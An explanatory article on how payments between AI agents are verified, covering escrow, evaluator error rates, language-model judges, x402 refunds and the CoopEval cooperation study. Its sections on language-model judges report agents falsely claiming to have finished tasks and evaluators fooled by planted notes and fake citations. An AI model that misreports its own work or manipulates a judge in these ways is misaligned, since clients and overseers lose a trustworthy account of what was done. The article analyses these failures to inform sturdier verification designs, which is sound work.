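An escrow contract can check that a provider signed a file, or that the file has the agreed digital fingerprint, but not whether a translation in the file, for example, is accurate. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* quotes a developer's complaint that "everyone verifies the payment, nobody verifies the work." A person or another program has to judge the work, and that judgment determines whether the provider is paid.

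An AP2 mandate doesn't confirm delivery either, because it proves only that the agent had permission. As de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) point out in *RAILS*, an agent can have its owner's authority, pay an honest merchant and receive exactly what it ordered, yet still leave the owner worse off because it ordered the wrong thing.

### Why two strangers need a third party

Suppose the translation agent and a client want to swap a file for $10, and neither trusts the other. Whoever goes first takes a risk, because the client could keep the file without paying or the agent could keep the money without sending the file. Swapping in small pieces reduces the possible loss, but one side still gets its last piece first and can stop without sending its own. On a slow network, neither side can tell a delayed message from a partner who has quit.

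Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, define an exchange as fair if two honest parties with the right goods complete the swap, the procedure always finishes for an honest party, and no honest party loses anything valuable if the other cheats. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that no procedure can achieve this without some process that everyone trusts in advance. The trusted party doesn't have to handle every exchange, though. In Asokan, Shoup and Waidner's protocol for swapping digital signatures, it acts only if one side cheats or crashes.

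A blockchain can be the trusted party when a program can test the goods. *FileBounty* (2020) describes a system called FairSwap, in which the seller sends the buyer an encrypted file and then reveals the key on the blockchain. If the decrypted file is wrong, the buyer complains to a contract that decides the dispute. An older method uses a cryptographic proof that the encrypted answer is correct. The buyer learns nothing about the answer until the seller reveals the key to collect the money. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* traces this method to a 2016 demonstration called "pay-to-sudoku". These methods are consistent with the impossibility result because both sides trust the blockchain, as *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) explains.

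The test also has to capture what the buyer wants. Pagnia and colleagues imagine a buyer who checks a text only for certain keywords. A seller who knows the keywords can string them together into nonsense and collect the payment. The exchange is formally fair, since the text passed the agreed test, but the buyer has paid for something useless.

### When delivery pays better than cheating

For most work no such test exists, and the evaluator will sometimes be wrong. Let *p* be the price and *c* the provider's cost. Let *r* be the chance that the evaluator wrongly rejects good work and *a* the chance that it wrongly accepts worthless work. A provider that does the job expects to earn *p*(1 − *r*) − *c*. One that submits a worthless file, at no cost, expects *pa*. Delivering is at least as profitable if

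*p*(1 − *r* − *a*) ≥ *c*.

Take the $10 translation that costs $6 to produce, and suppose the evaluator rejects 5% of good work.

| | *a* = 20% | *a* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| *p*(1 − *r* − *a*) | $7.50 | $5.50 |
| Expected profit from delivering | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Expected profit from a worthless file | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| More profitable choice | Deliver | Cheat |

The threshold is *a* = 35%. Above it, an honest provider would still deliver but would earn less than its dishonest rivals. Both kinds of error weaken the incentive to deliver equally. If the two error rates add up to 100%, as they do when an evaluator tosses a coin, no price is high enough to make delivering more profitable than not delivering.

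A deposit helps in the same way as a higher price. If the provider loses a deposit *D* whenever the evaluator rejects its work, the condition becomes (*p* + *D*)(1 − *r* − *a*) ≥ *c*. If *a* is 40%, a deposit of 91 cents is enough to make delivery worthwhile.

Letting the provider resubmit has the opposite effect. If worthless work has a 20% chance of passing each time, independently of earlier attempts, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Good work then almost always passes, but the left side of the inequality still falls from $7.50 to about $5.12. Cheating therefore becomes more profitable.

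Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, analyses an escrow that calls an arbiter only when the two sides disagree. A buyer who complains places a wager, and the seller either gives up or matches it. The winner receives the price and its own wager back, while the loser's wager pays the arbiter. If the price is *x* and the arbiter errs with probability *γ*, honesty is the best choice for both sides when the wager *λ* satisfies

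*xγ*/(1 − *γ*) < *λ* < *x*(1 − *γ*)/*γ*.

The wager must be large enough to deter a cheating seller from contesting the complaint, but not so large that it deters an honest one. Such a wager exists only if the arbiter is right more than half the time. For a $10 job and an arbiter that errs 20% of the time, any wager between $2.50 and $40 works. With a $10 wager, a cheating seller loses an average of $6 by contesting the complaint rather than giving up, while an honest seller gains an average of $6. Without wagers or deposits, if an evaluator made both kinds of error 20% of the time, our translation agent would make the same average profit by cheating as by working.

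Wagers can support honest trade even when the arbiter is fairly inaccurate, but both sides need spare money to lock up. The analysis also assumes that the arbiter's error rate is fixed, so it doesn't cover a seller who finds a way to fool the arbiter reliably.

### Seven ways to decide

ERC-8004's validation registry could publish verdicts from any of these methods, but the standard doesn't say which to use.

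| Method | Cost | Delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client approves | Almost nothing | Until the client replies | The client rejects good work or ignores it |
| A named evaluator approves | A fee for each job | Seconds for software, hours or days for a person | Collusion, bribery or inaction |
| A language model judges | Usually cents | Seconds or minutes | Work or evidence that looks convincing but is wrong |
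| Acceptance unless challenged | Little unless somebody objects | The whole challenge period | The client does not check in time |
| A jury of staked voters decides | Fees for several voters | Often days | Voters collude, or guess what the majority will say |
| Somebody re-runs the task | About as much as the first run | At least as long as the first run | Results that vary from one run to the next |
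| Cryptography or hardware proves which program ran | Prohibitive for large models with cryptography, modest with hardware | Long with cryptography, short with hardware | A valid proof of a useless result, or a flaw in the hardware |

A named evaluator can be a person who has a limited time to decide. In the ERC-8183 thread, the operator of one agent service described a system that holds each proposed transaction until somebody approves or declines it or a time limit passes. The operator uses it only for high-stakes decisions, because a person's time would cost more than most small jobs.

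When work is accepted unless someone challenges it, the parties don't have to pay an evaluator for jobs that go well. Under *ADRP* (2026), a draft standard for disputes involving agents, silence counts as approval, and the parties choose a pool of arbiters before any dispute. Only owners can file a dispute, and they pay a fee that goes back to the winner. The fee discourages frivolous complaints, but it also makes a genuine complaint about a one-cent purchase pointless.

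How closely the client has to check depends partly on whether the agent puts up a deposit. Suppose a justified challenge always succeeds and an unjustified one always fails. In the $10 translation job, the agent then has a reason to work only if the client catches at least 60% of worthless files. If the agent also puts up a $20 deposit, catching 20% is enough, so the client could inspect one job in five at random.

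A jury can reduce random errors. If three voters each err 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority errs 10.4% of the time, which raises the left side of the inequality from $6 to $7.92. Three copies of the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain could be much smaller. Staked juries usually reward voters for agreeing with the majority, which encourages honest votes only if each voter expects the others to vote honestly.

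#### Re-running the task and proving what ran

Running a model again can confirm its answer if the same input always produces the same output. Language models' outputs usually vary, but *EigenAI* (Alves, Patankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes the variation by using one fixed type of graphics processor. The operator publishes an encrypted, signed record of each answer. During a challenge period, anyone can request a second run, and a mismatch shows that the operator didn't return the model's actual output.

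Cryptography can prove the same thing without a second run, but the computation required grows faster than the size of the model. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) describes such proofs as infeasible for models with billions of parameters. A secure area of a processor, which runs a program in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran, needs less computation, but users have to trust the hardware's maker.

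All these techniques show which computation ran, but they don't show whether its result is any good. Suppose a client pays for a particular model to translate a contract, and the model turns "shall not" into "shall". The proof will be valid and a second run will produce the same mistake, even though the translation reverses an obligation.

Such records still narrow a dispute. The same participant in the ERC-8183 thread attaches fingerprints of the input and output to each piece of work. If the submitted file matches the output's fingerprint, the two sides can agree on what the agent produced and argue only about its quality.

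### How well language models judge

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes AI judges for complex tasks, because a smart contract cannot interpret an open-ended result. A judge would receive the work and the terms and return a pass or fail, which the contract would then act on.

Some tests of such judges are encouraging. For *HealthAdminBench* (2026), human reviewers assessed 60 healthcare administration subtasks that GPT-5.4 had already graded. They agreed with the model in 112 of 120 reviews (93.3%), as often as they agreed with one another. If the judge erred at the same rate on good and bad work, the left side of the inequality for our $10 job would be $8.67. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy on 150 verdicts that the researchers checked by hand.

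But a judge can have high overall accuracy and still have a high *a*. If 90 of 100 submissions are good, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate, yet a provider would do best never to work. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines what judges miss in the work of deployed transaction agents, cites 2025 research in which judges recognised fewer than a quarter of bad answers. With *a* above 75%, the left side is below $2.50 even if the judge never rejects good work.

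*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a case that matters for escrow, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but hasn't. It measured how often a judge model rated a real success above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On customer-service tasks, none of the five judge models scored above 0.65, whatever the prompt. Giving Claude Sonnet the complete task specification changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632.

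On a second set of tasks, which required agents to change records in apps, the judges treated long sequences of actions as evidence of success. They consistently rated agents that admitted failure below agents that failed but claimed success. An escrow that relied on these judges would reward false claims of success. A purpose-built detector scored 0.953 on the same data, so the data contained signs of failure that the judges had missed.

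The type of work matters too. In *Lean4Agent* (2026), GPT-5.5 assessed written plans for agents' work. Its verdicts mostly matched a formal checker's on plans for understanding research papers, but on software plans they did not closely match either the checker's verdicts or how well the plans performed.

#### Fooling the judge on purpose

These error rates come mostly from ordinary mistakes. A provider that wants to be paid without doing the work will look for the worthless file most likely to pass, so the relevant *a* is the judge's error rate on that file.

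*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several ways of manipulating evaluators and found that crude ones often backfired. Planting a note to the evaluator in bad answers raised Claude Haiku's accuracy from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it counted the note against the answer. The same kind of note reversed 24% to 33% of the correct verdicts of Kev-4B, a small model specialised for such decisions. Making the worse answer longer, an old trick, had little effect.

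Fake citations worked much better, changing about 30% of the verdicts of every general-purpose judge in the test, including Claude Opus with extended reasoning. False evidence also succeeded more often than commands in the attacks on payment and shopping agents described earlier. A judge can learn to ignore an order to approve, but it has to consider evidence to reach a verdict.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose restricting the evidence that can support a payment. The parties would agree on a minimum standard of evidence in advance, and several verifiers would state what evidence they had relied on. For a programming job, the contract might accept a log from an independent testing service but not the agent's own statement that the tests had passed. This would prevent an agent from being paid on the basis of its own claims, though somebody would still have to choose tests that matter.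 The paper describes a design by a company's staff and doesn't show how often the system would decide correctly.

### A model that rules on one-cent refunds

x402r, a project that adds refunds to x402, has built a language-model arbiter on a test network. Its demonstration sells weather data for one cent:

1. An agent pays, and the cent goes into escrow. The agent receives the data.
2. The agent requests a refund, claiming that the data said it was sunny when it was raining.
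3. The seller's software automatically submits evidence in reply.
4. The arbiter's model reads both sides' evidence and decides.
5. The arbiter's software submits the ruling to the blockchain, which approves or denies the refund.

According to BackTrackCo's *x402r Verifiable Arbiter on EigenCloud*, the arbiter runs in secure hardware and uses EigenAI with a fixed seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The arbiter publishes a fingerprint of the prompt, the seed and the response. Anyone with the prompt can rerun the model and check that it gives the same ruling.

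This protects both parties from an operator who secretly changes rulings. It does not establish whether it rained, since the model's evidence comes from the parties themselves. A weather service that both parties accept would be a better source, and ordinary code could then make the comparison.

A disadvantage of repeatable rulings is that a party that can reconstruct the prompt can test hundreds of versions of its evidence in private and submit the one that wins. This is the keyword problem again, with a much more complicated test. Choosing the model at random after the evidence is submitted would make rehearsal harder, but would also make the outcome less predictable for honest parties.

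### Refunds for x402

The arbiter can only work if someone can still reverse the payment, and a basic x402 purchase doesn't allow that. *Add authCapture scheme specification*, by x402r's developer A1igator (2026), proposes a scheme that holds the money first. The x402 Foundation accepted the specification on 13 May. The scheme uses the Commerce Payments Protocol, an escrow contract from Coinbase and Shopify. The seller's terms name a "capture authorizer", which can be a facilitator or another smart contract.

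| Action | Who can trigger it | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | Capture authorizer, with the buyer's signature | From the buyer into escrow |
| Capture | Capture authorizer | From escrow to the seller |
| Void | Capture authorizer | From escrow back to the buyer |
| Reclaim | Buyer, after the capture deadline | From escrow back to the buyer |
| Refund | Capture authorizer, before the refund deadline | From other funds to the buyer |

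The last row matters because a captured payment has left escrow, and Base's *Refund a payment* explains that refunding it requires replacement funds. The scheme also has a version that skips the hold and pays the seller at once. A reviewer asked what this added, since the buyer seemed safer with the money in escrow. A1igator replied that sellers with few refunds want their money quickly, and that a marketplace or a seller's deposit could cover the refunds. In that version, the buyer is protected only if whoever promised to cover refunds has the money to do so.

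The longest argument was about who should decide. The reviewer wanted the facilitator to decide, so that a buyer could learn from the first reply how to get a refund. A1igator objected that this would require too much trust in facilitators and would exclude independent arbiters. A developer from Boson, a rival escrow project, saw a problem with both. If the authorizer is an ordinary account, the buyer must trust its owner instead of the seller. If it is a contract, the buyer's agent must understand that contract's rules.

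Those rules determine who loses when nobody acts. In x402r's example with Kleros, a system of staked jurors, the seller gets the money after a waiting period. In its example with an AI arbiter, the buyer gets the money back. A critic of ERC-8183 wanted the first default, while ERC-8183 itself uses the second. Fortytwo's *x402Escrow*, another escrow for x402, also refunds the buyer after a timeout.

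Circle's *Refund Protocol* (2025) limits an arbiter in a similar way. The arbiter can refund a payment to an address the buyer named in advance but can't send it anywhere else. If nobody refunds the payment during the lock-up period, the seller can withdraw it without the arbiter's help. As Circle acknowledges, a dishonest arbiter could still steal a pair of boots by buying them through a second account and approving its own refund after they arrive.

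### The Agentic Settlement Protocol

In larger purchases, the seller's deadlines may also conflict with the escrow's. For example, an airline may hold a seat until 6 p.m. If the escrow refunds the buyer at 5 p.m. and the airline issues the ticket at 5:30, the airline is not paid for it.

Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose a way to coordinate the two systems. Their draft, dated 31 August, is unrelated to the Agent Settlement Protocol that implements ERC-8183. An operator runs the payments, and software called a connector links it to the seller's booking or ordering system. A ticket costing $512.40 might sell as follows:

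1. The connector reserves a seat, which the airline will hold until 6:00.
2. The airline, or software with authority to sign for it, signs an offer with three deadlines. The connector must order the ticket by 5:54, the escrow hold ends at 5:59 and the reservation ends at 6:00.
3. The buyer's agent signs a payment tied to that exact offer, and the operator moves the money into escrow.
4. The connector orders the ticket and signs a receipt with the ticket number.
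5. The operator sends the receipt's fingerprint to the escrow. The contract checks that the stated time of issue is no later than 5:54, pays the airline $504.71 and takes a fee of $7.69.
6. If the airline can't issue the ticket, the operator returns the money. If the operator disappears, anybody can trigger the return after 5:59.

The gap between 5:54 and 5:59 gives the blockchain time to record the payment. If the operator is too slow, the buyer can take the money back even though the airline has issued the ticket. In that case, the protocol requires the operator to pay the airline, because the operator chose the length of the gap.

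#### What counts as delivery

The offer also states which evidence will release the money, so the agent can decide whether to accept it before signing.

| Level | Evidence that triggers payment | Time to challenge | Typical purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A result that the blockchain can verify | None | Digital assets |
| Data commitment | A receipt signed by the connector | About 24 hours | Travel, parcels, confirmed appointments |
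| Attested | The seller's signed statement | About 72 hours | Repairs, custom orders, invoices |
| Subjective | The buyer's approval or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | Translations and other freelance work |

The receipt for a flight proves that the connector reported at a particular time that the airline had issued a ticket, and that this report can't be changed later. It doesn't prove that the report is true. The buyer can check the ticket number with the airline, and a mismatch is strong evidence against the operator. A receipt is therefore much better than an unsupported claim, but somebody has to check it within the 24 hours.

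At the two middle levels, the seller receives the money before the challenge period ends. A successful challenger is repaid from the seller's account and reserves, then from a pool that the operator funds. To keep that pool solvent, the operator limits how much each seller can owe in possible refunds, and counts each offer toward the limit as soon as it issues the offer. Otherwise, a seller with $10,000 left under its limit could receive a hundred $1,000 offers at once, much as simultaneous payments can exceed an agent's daily cap.

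At the subjective level, the money stays in escrow. This protects our translation agent's client but still leaves open who judges the translation. As in ERC-8183, the arbiter has to rule before the client can reclaim the money.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues have not yet measured a deployed version. They plan to start with one seller, one stablecoin and the data-commitment level, and to add arbitration of subjective work only after testing this setup. The first results will therefore show whether the deadlines work, which is useful for travel and shopping, but will provide little evidence about jobs whose quality is in dispute.

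### Which tasks anyone can check

The most suitable method depends on how much of the promised result a program can test.

| Task | What a program can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging tokens on a blockchain | The whole result | Almost nothing |
| Solving a puzzle or supplying a file with a known fingerprint | That the answer or file is correct | Whether the buyer asked for the right thing |
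| Running a named model on a given input | Which model ran and what it produced | Whether the output is useful |
| Writing code that passes agreed tests | Whether it passes | Faults that the tests miss |
| Booking a flight or sending a parcel | Whether the receipt matches the supplier's record | Whether the record is true |
| Translating a document or writing a report | Length, format and whether cited sources exist | Accuracy and usefulness |
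| Giving trading advice | When the provider gave it and how it turned out | Whether the result came from skill or luck |

The last task can use a method that a contributor to the ERC-8183 thread proposed for trading agents. The agent publishes a fingerprint of its decision, makes the trade and reveals the decision later. Anyone can then confirm that the decision came before the outcome. The agent could still publish fingerprints of a hundred decisions and reveal only the successful ones, so clients would need to count the unrevealed fingerprints too.

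A client can sometimes make a job easier to verify by describing it differently. If the job is "make the program pass these 50 tests" instead of "fix this program", a computer can do most of the checking that would otherwise need a judge. The client should keep the tests secret until the provider submits its work, because otherwise the provider could write code that only passes the tests. The client can publish a fingerprint of the tests when it funds the job, so that it can't substitute harder ones after seeing the result.

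## CoopEval, contracts compared with other ways to sustain cooperation

In most paid work, somebody has to judge whether the provider delivered. Simple games avoid this problem because the software records what each player did, so researchers can use them to test whether agents will enter a binding contract when one is available. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with six language models and compared contracts with three other ways to support cooperation. Contracts produced the highest average payoffs, though nearly all of their lead over the second-best method came from one game.

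### Why everyone has to sign

A contract in CoopEval takes effect only if every player signs it. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed why promises of payment can fail when the recipient doesn't have to sign them, even though the recipient seems only to gain. In their model, each player first announces binding payments to the other that depend on what both of them do, and then they play the game.

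In one example, two people decide whether to contribute to a shared project. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. This prisoner's dilemma appears to be solved if each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Neither can then gain by not contributing, and the payments cancel out when both contribute.

But the first player can do better by promising instead to pay the second slightly more than 1 for every contribution either of them makes. The first player would now lose more than it gains by contributing, so it doesn't contribute, while the second still gains slightly by contributing. The first player ends up with almost 3 instead of 2, and the second with almost nothing. The second player could make the same kind of promise. The game never pays more than 4 in total, so they can't both get 3, and no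 stable pair of promises leads both to contribute.

The trick is worthwhile only if a player earns more by defecting and paying the other to cooperate than by mutual cooperation. In this example, the player earns 4 − 1 = 3 with the trick and 2 from mutual cooperation. CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the deposit example at the start, so the trick earns 3 − 1 = 2 there, no more than mutual cooperation, and one-sided promises can support cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues cite the result as showing that such promises fail in the prisoner's dilemma, which is too broad because they fail only for some payoffs.

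Jackson and Wilkie suggest that players may need to negotiate contracts together and rule out later one-sided promises. Adding a third party also makes a pledge harder to cancel. Suppose a player pledges to pay 100 if it defects. If there is only one other player, that player can cancel the pledge by promising to pay the 100 back. If the player instead pledges 100 to each of two others, either one would have to promise 200 to cancel the pledge but would receive only 100. The third party needs no other role in the game, and Jackson and Wilkie compare this to placing deposits in escrow. The protection can fail if the third party works with one of the players, as when a provider controls the evaluator of its own job.

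### Earlier tests of formal contracts

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, tested contracts on agents that learn by trial and error and use no language. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept it. The contract then changes the agents' rewards directly, so no agent can break it. The paper proves that if the proposer has enough contracts to choose from, every equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward.

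The proposer, however, gets all the benefit. The others will accept anything at least as good as having no contract, so the proposer need not offer them more than that. In a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for cooperation and 1 each for defection, the proposer could charge a signing fee of almost 1, finishing with almost 3 and leaving the other player with barely more than 1. The best total is no longer guaranteed if several agents can propose contracts, though that might seem fairer.

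The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one game, Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents neglect it. Under the contract, an agent received some of the others' rewards for each piece of waste it removed. In almost every game, agents with contracts earned far more in total than agents without them, and more than agents that could only send each other voluntary gifts. The main exception was a game with two agents and so many apples that they hardly competed.

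In the more complicated games, agents had difficulty learning which contracts to sign and often settled on poor ones. They did better when they were first trained under randomly chosen contracts, so they learned what each contract was worth before they had to choose. A language model can skip this training because it can read the terms.

Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt with language models in Minecraft, described in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*. Two agents, Gizmo and Glitch, negotiated in English over a deposit of iron and diamonds. They immediately agreed that Gizmo should mine the iron, which was worth 48 emeralds to Gizmo, and that Glitch should mine the diamonds, which were worth 30 emeralds to Glitch. They then negotiated how much Gizmo should pay Glitch to even out their earnings.

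Gizmo offered 10 emeralds. Glitch added the 10 to its own total without subtracting it from Gizmo's, and asked for 14. Gizmo then proposed 9, which would have left each with 39. Glitch asked for 11 because diamonds take more effort to mine, and Gizmo agreed, leaving Gizmo with 37 and Glitch with 41. Yocum and colleagues found that contracts improved the total in both games they tried, but they describe the experiments as preliminary.

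### Four games and four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All date from 2024 or 2025. The models played every possible combination of opponents in four social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are those of the deposit example, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection.
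- **Public goods game.** Three players each have one point to keep or contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each point it gives.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the one who named the lower number gets 2 more than that number, and the other gets 2 less than it.
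- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the investor cooperates and the other keeps the returns, the investor gets nothing and the other gets 20.

CoopEval instructed each model to maximize its own points. Its prompts left out the games' names and called the actions A0 and A1 to make models less likely to repeat a textbook answer. In a published example, Gemini still identified the "classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs alone.

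The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. The last column below gives the strategy that can sustain cooperation under each.

| Mechanism | What it adds | How it can sustain cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | Cooperate until somebody defects, then defect |
| Reputation | Players change partners each round and see their new partner's recent history | Defect against anyone with a bad record |
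| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published rule choose their action | The mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates to it |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments for each action | Each cooperator collects a payment from every other player |

CoopEval tested two versions of reputation. In the simpler one, players saw what had happened in their partner's recent games. In the fuller version, they also saw the histories of the partner's earlier opponents, which helps distinguish a player who cheated from one who was punishing a cheater.

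Contracts went through four steps:

1. Each model proposed a whole number for each action. A player who took an action with a positive number would receive that many points from the others, and a player who took one with a negative number would pay them.
2. The models voted on the proposals, approving as many as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, and a random draw settled ties.
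3. Each model decided whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if all of them signed.
4. The models played, and the software adjusted their points.

### What the theorem promises

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than some equilibrium of the original game does, including cooperation in all four dilemmas. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough. If it is 80%, players can expect four more rounds on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round if the other player stops cooperating, so defecting lowers the player's expected total. The models in the experiment saw only the last three rounds, and the paper proves a somewhat weaker result for that case.

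The proof for contracts uses a payment large enough to make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do, as in the deposit example. Knowing this, every player should propose, vote for and sign such a contract.

Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If the other players intend to refuse every contract and defect, signing one changes nothing and cooperating loses points. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that agents will achieve it. It also gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another, so the differences in the experiment reflect how these particular models behave.

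### What the models did

The scores below run from 0, the average payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the average payoff when everyone cooperates. The four game columns show the study's payoffs converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
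| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simpler | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated, and it earned the least. Most of the models therefore showed little disposition to cooperate, at least when told to maximize their own points.

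Contracts and mediation were about equally effective in three of the four games. They differed in the public goods game, where mediation works only if all three players delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. A signed contract is less vulnerable to one player's mistake because it can make cooperation each player's best choice regardless of what the others do.

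In the trust game, simple repetition did better than contracts. Contracts also did worse than every other mechanism in a fifth game, the stag hunt, which CoopEval included as a check and in which players need only coordinate on the outcome that is best for everyone. The average payoff was 4.33 with contracts and between 4.71 and 4.96 with the other mechanisms, compared with 5 for full cooperation. GPT-4o and Qwen did particularly badly with contracts, which suggests that a contract can confuse weaker models when they hardly need one.

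A high score can also mean harm to people outside the game. The traveler's dilemma represents two sellers who could keep their prices high but are tempted to undercut each other, so contracts that raised its score from 0.06 to 0.71 helped the sellers collude. Jackson and Wilkie similarly conclude that two firms competing on price can sustain the monopoly price if each promises to pay the other if it undercuts.

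#### Why reputation did so poorly

The histories in this experiment were accurate, whereas ERC-8004's reviews are easy to fake. Even so, the models made poor use of the histories. When a partner had just defected, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. But they cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Geminis defected at least half the time, so many models had records of defection from the start. Giving the models more information about their partners' past opponents or showing them a longer history made the results worse. Better record-keeping might therefore do little for agents like these unless something also helps them interpret the records.

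#### Selection for higher earners

The last column of the table shows the estimated result if owners gradually switched to the models that earned the most. The estimate comes from a standard simulation in evolutionary game theory, which started with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps. A model's share grew when it earned more than the average. Without a mechanism, the few cooperators disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that failed to cooperate disappeared, and the rest cooperated almost perfectly.

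This is encouraging because competition between self-interested agents often destroys cooperation. But the simulation was limited to the six models in the study, so it could not produce an agent designed to exploit weak contract proposals. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

### How a model can score more than 1

Under contracts, individual models' average scores ranged from 0.45 for GPT-4o to 1.14 for Gemini without reasoning. Gemini with reasoning scored 1.06, GPT-5.2 0.83, Qwen 0.78 and Claude 0.56.

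A score above 1 means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. This is possible because contracts can move points between players, but they cannot create points, so one player's excess comes out of another's payoff. In the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 it would have earned under full cooperation. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed.

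Claude's low average is very uncertain, because CoopEval ran each combination of models only three times and the results varied widely. CoopEval describes Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts, a problem that mostly disappeared once selection had removed the occasional defectors. Still, a contract that benefits the group may not benefit every member, and an agent that signs bad terms can leave its owner worse off than having no contract would.

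### The contracts the models proposed

An example prompt in the paper's appendix shows a contract with these terms, without saying which model proposed it:

- A player who chooses A0 receives 18 points from the others.
- A player who chooses A1 pays 3 points to the others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, A0 means cooperating and A1 means defecting. Applied to that game, the contract would give the following payoffs.

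| What the players do | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Only the second defects | (0, 3) | (21, −18) |
| Only the first defects | (3, 0) | (−18, 21) |
| Both defect | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The contract makes cooperation the best choice by a much larger margin than necessary. A difference of just over 1 point between the two actions would have been enough, and this contract has a difference of 21. The excess does no harm as long as nobody makes a mistake, but the models submitted probabilities instead of single actions, and GPT-4o sometimes randomized deliberately to "stay unpredictable". Against a reliable cooperator, a model that defects 5% of the time under this contract averages 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 18 = 1 point, the same as it would get from mutual defection, while its opponent averages almost 3.

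Another example shows a winning contract that awards 5 points for A1 and deducts 2 for A0. A0 is the cooperative action in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the trust game, so this contract would reward defection in any of them. The prompt does not identify the game, and these terms may come from a test of the software. The example still shows that voting and signing don't guarantee sensible terms.

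Tewolde and colleagues tested whether each proposed contract, once signed, would make cooperating at least as good for a player as any alternative, whatever the other players did. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals passed this test, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% did. The trust game was harder, with 83% of Claude's proposals passing and between 50% and 67% of the other models'.

The trust game may have been harder partly because it needs a larger payment. The player who keeps the returns gets 20 instead of 10, so the contract's payments have to favor cooperating by at least 10 points. The contract's two numbers apply to both players, though only one of them gains that much by defecting. A model that wrote a contract with the prisoner's dilemma in mind would set the payment far too low.

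Weak proposals did less damage than these figures suggest, because players needed only one good proposal and the vote filtered out many of the weaker ones. In every game except the trust game, at least one contract won approval from all the players 70% to 90% of the time. Players then signed the winning contract even more often.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for selfish reasons. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, sorted this reasoning into 15 categories, and most of it concerned the player's own payoff or its best response to the other players. Under contracts and mediation, the models hardly ever considered whether they could trust the others, and a binding contract should make such trust unnecessary. However, a model's written reasoning may not show everything that influenced its choice.

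### From the game to a blockchain

CoopEval's software enforced every contract at no cost and without error. A smart contract comes closest to such enforcement when the actions are payments, such as contributions to a shared fund. If the job were a translation, an evaluator would have to decide whether the work counts as action A0 or A1, and could get it wrong.

Large penalties make such errors more harmful. If the contract above mistook one cooperator for a defector, that player would lose 21 points in a game where cooperation earns 2. A contract with a smaller difference in points between the two actions would limit this loss, but it would also deter less cheating when the evaluator misses some of it. The models never faced this tradeoff, because the software always read their actions correctly.

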